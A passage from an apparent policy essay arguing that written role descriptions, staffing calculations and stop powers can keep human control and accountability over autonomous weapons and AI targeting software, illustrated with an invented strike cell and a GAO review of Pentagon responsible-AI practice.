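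Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks in the area, or who would be responsible if they then attacked unlawfully. Under Directive 3000.09, a particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but tanks in general are not. If the drones cannot tell the original tanks from others, they are arguably no longer attacking what the operator selected, which would mean the brigade is using an autonomous weapon without the approval it needs.

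Two sentences in the brigade's order could prevent this. One would state whether the drones may pursue tanks that leave the formation, and how far. The other would state when the drones' permission to attack expires. The commander would then have made the decision, and everyone could judge it later.

Role descriptions make an inquiry easier because investigators can compare what each person did with what he or she was supposed to do. For this to work, the unit also has to log each person's actions and what he or she saw and when.

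Van Diggelen and colleagues also say that a machine may carry out moral decisions people have already made but may not make any itself. They admit the boundary is hard to draw. A guided torpedo clearly carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. A naval mine that waits for a particular ship's sound has a less exact target, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has even more freedom.

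Their summary goes too far, however, when it rules out "any autonomous machine behavior that influences the decision's outcome". Software that ranks targets influences the outcome by affecting which ones people look at. Taken literally, this condition would forbid most decision-support systems, and van Diggelen and colleagues don't appear to want that. A more practical rule would let software influence a decision if its role description states how and somebody is assigned to look for what it left out.

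### An invented strike cell

Suppose a team at a headquarters, made up of four people and a decision-support system, prepares attacks on buildings and other fixed sites. Nobody is shooting at the team, and most targets can wait a day.

| Role | Decides or does | Information needed | Limits | Power to stop | Answers or reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Decides whether to attack | Analyst's finding, legal advice, age of the evidence, dangers left out of the harm estimate | Cannot approve an unchecked target | Can cancel an attack until nobody can recall or divert the weapon | Higher commander |
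| Intelligence analyst | Decides whether the evidence supports the target's label | Original reports, old and new images, earlier analysts' remarks | Needs an image from the past seven days; does not choose weapons | Can put a target on hold; only the commander can lift the hold, in writing | Commander |
| Legal adviser | Advises whether the attack would be lawful | Everything the commander receives, and any doubts the analyst recorded | Does not confirm what the site is | Can put a target on hold until a senior lawyer outside the cell reviews it | Commander, with direct access to that lawyer |
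| System operator | Runs the software and watches for faults | State of the data feeds, known faults, recent software changes | Cannot mark a target as checked or change the software's limits | Can take the software offline | Commander |
| Decision-support system | Ranks possible targets and flags old or conflicting records | Connected databases, with the date of each entry | Cannot approve a target, choose a weapon or lift a hold | Blocks a target if its record has no recent check | Reports to the operator; cannot answer for anything |

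Suppose the software ranks a warehouse near the top of the target list. The warehouse is recorded as an ammunition store, but the entry is three years old, so the software blocks the target until someone checks it. The operator passes the target to the analyst with the warning attached. The analyst compares an old image with one from this week, sees that the guard towers are gone and market stalls now stand outside, and puts the target on hold.

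The commander can lift the hold, because otherwise the analyst would be in command of the strike. But the commander must give written reasons, and the legal adviser sees them along with the analyst's doubts. The adviser can then assess the strike's legality knowing that the supposed ammunition store may be a market.

The table needs three more rules for when a recent image, the commander or the software is unavailable. If there is no recent image, the cell puts the target on hold. If the cell cannot reach the commander, a named deputy takes over with the same limits, and if there is no deputy, nobody launches an attack. If the operator takes the software offline, the analyst may continue by hand, but at the analyst's own pace.

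The machine's row needs a longer description, which could come from the *Responsible AI in Defence Toolkit*, an Australian checklist that Devitt draws on. The checklist covers what the AI does, what information it needs, what it produces, whom or what its actions affect, in what setting people will use it, and how it fits into the wider system of control. The entry on the information the AI needs would have to show that a database containing analysts' remarks was not connected.

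### Whether the cell has enough people

The table, with its single analyst, works for one warehouse. Suppose instead that the software proposes 200 targets a day and each takes ten minutes to check. An analyst on an eight-hour shift can check 48, so the cell needs five analysts. Four would leave eight targets unchecked every day, and a single analyst would have to check one every 2.4 minutes to keep up.

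Five analysts are enough only if nobody takes a break, attends a briefing or comes across a difficult case. If each analyst spends six and a half hours of the shift on checks, the cell needs six. To fill six posts seven days a week with people who work five days, it needs nine.

The commander has the same problem, because two hundred decisions in eight hours leave 2.4 minutes for each. That is very little time to read a finding, consider legal advice and think about what the harm estimate omits. The commander could let a deputy decide on targets at remote sites with no civilians nearby, but would still answer for the deputy's decisions. Otherwise the cell has to attack fewer targets.

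Targets also arrive unevenly. Five analysts can check a total of 30 an hour, so if 100 arrive together after a large intelligence find, the last will wait more than three hours. A commander under pressure will be tempted to approve some without checks. The table therefore forbids approving unchecked targets, rather than only requiring analysts to check as many as they can.

Analysts could feasibly check this many targets. Before the attack on Iran, American staff approved more than 1,000 targets within a few days. At ten minutes each, 1,000 checks would take about 167 hours, or three eight-hour days for seven analysts. Ten minutes might be enough to notice that a site recorded as a naval facility is a football pitch, but it would often be too little to establish what happens inside an ordinary house.

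The role description of the commander, or of whoever sets the daily number of targets, should include the staffing calculation. That officer should have to certify that there are enough analysts for that number of targets, and to lower it when, for example, two analysts are ill.

### Blame on junior staff

A written duty lets investigators identify the person who held it. If the market in the example burns, the file will show which analyst checked the record, and that analyst may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures in the software and the staffing. Superiors might even welcome the role table, since they could point to a duty that a junior officer had accepted.

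Devitt cites the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from civilian deaths caused by an institution's procedures, training and rules of engagement. Crawford writes that armed forces typically blame individuals for disproportionate harm and overlook the processes behind it. If she is right, a document full of individual duties could reinforce that habit.

The remedy is to write the superiors' duties as precisely as the analyst's. If the description requires ten minutes for each check and the officer in charge allowed two, the file that names the analyst will also show that the officer broke the rule first. The analyst should also have the right to refuse a check when given less than the minimum time, and the target should then stay blocked. Directive 3000.09 shows that armed forces can write duties for very senior people, although those duties cover the approval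 of weapons, not the pace of a campaign.

This answer depends on who writes the table. A commander who drafts it alone has reason to be specific about the analyst's duties and vague about the workload. Someone outside the cell should therefore approve it, and the analysts should see their own rows before they accept them. An investigator may still prefer to blame a captain rather than a general, but the captain will have the table to show as evidence.

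### Initiative

The second objection is that people who follow a written role may stop thinking. Pigeau and McCann give the example of a work-to-rule, in which employees perform only their listed duties and the organisation runs badly. A system operator who notices an ambulance in the live video might say nothing, because identifying vehicles is the analyst's job. Van Diggelen and colleagues also want the division of tasks between people and machines to change with circumstances, which a fixed table could prevent.

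The table should settle who may start an attack, what evidence they need, and what happens when contact fails, but it need not tell the analyst how to study an image. The cell could also let any member stop an attack, even for a reason outside that member's role, while only the commander can start one. The operator who sees the ambulance would then have both the power and the duty to speak up.

Under such a rule, the cell would miss some valid attacks. If each of four people wrongly stopped 2 per cent of them, and their mistakes were independent, they would stop about 8 per cent, or 15 or 16 attacks on a day when all 200 targets were valid. A wrongly stopped attack matters little if the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow. In an air-defence battery facing incoming missiles, wrongly stopping a launch could be fatal, so the crew would need much narrower powers to stop one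 and more decisions made in advance.

The objection is therefore right about some kinds of work. A patrol that has lost its radio needs its commander's intent far more than it needs a table of roles. But a headquarters that processes hundreds of files a day already does routine work, so its members lose little freedom when someone writes down who checks the date.

### Practice and paper

People may also ignore the document. Practical drift eroded the flying rules in northern Iraq before the Black Hawk shootdown. A more recent example is the Pentagon's 2021 memo on responsible AI, which set out six principles that stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't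 always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results.

Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, but four said their projects' requirements did not align with them. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the document was "a memo" and not a department instruction.

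The office that promotes the principles is authorized to employ ten people, but only three of the posts were filled in February. GAO did not expect the Pentagon to fill the rest. It recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and define more clearly the responsibilities of the office in charge of AI oversight. The first recommendation matters more, because clearer responsibilities would not enable three people to do the work of ten.

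A role description helps against drift only if someone regularly compares it with what people do. In the strike cell, an inspector could add one false record to the queue each day, blocked so that no one could assign a weapon to it. After 30 days the inspector would know how many the analysts had caught and, from the log, how long they had spent on each. If they had caught 27 in the first month and 15 in the third, the checks would be getting worse even though every form was complete. The higher commander, who can lower the number of targets or send more analysts, should receive those figures directly.
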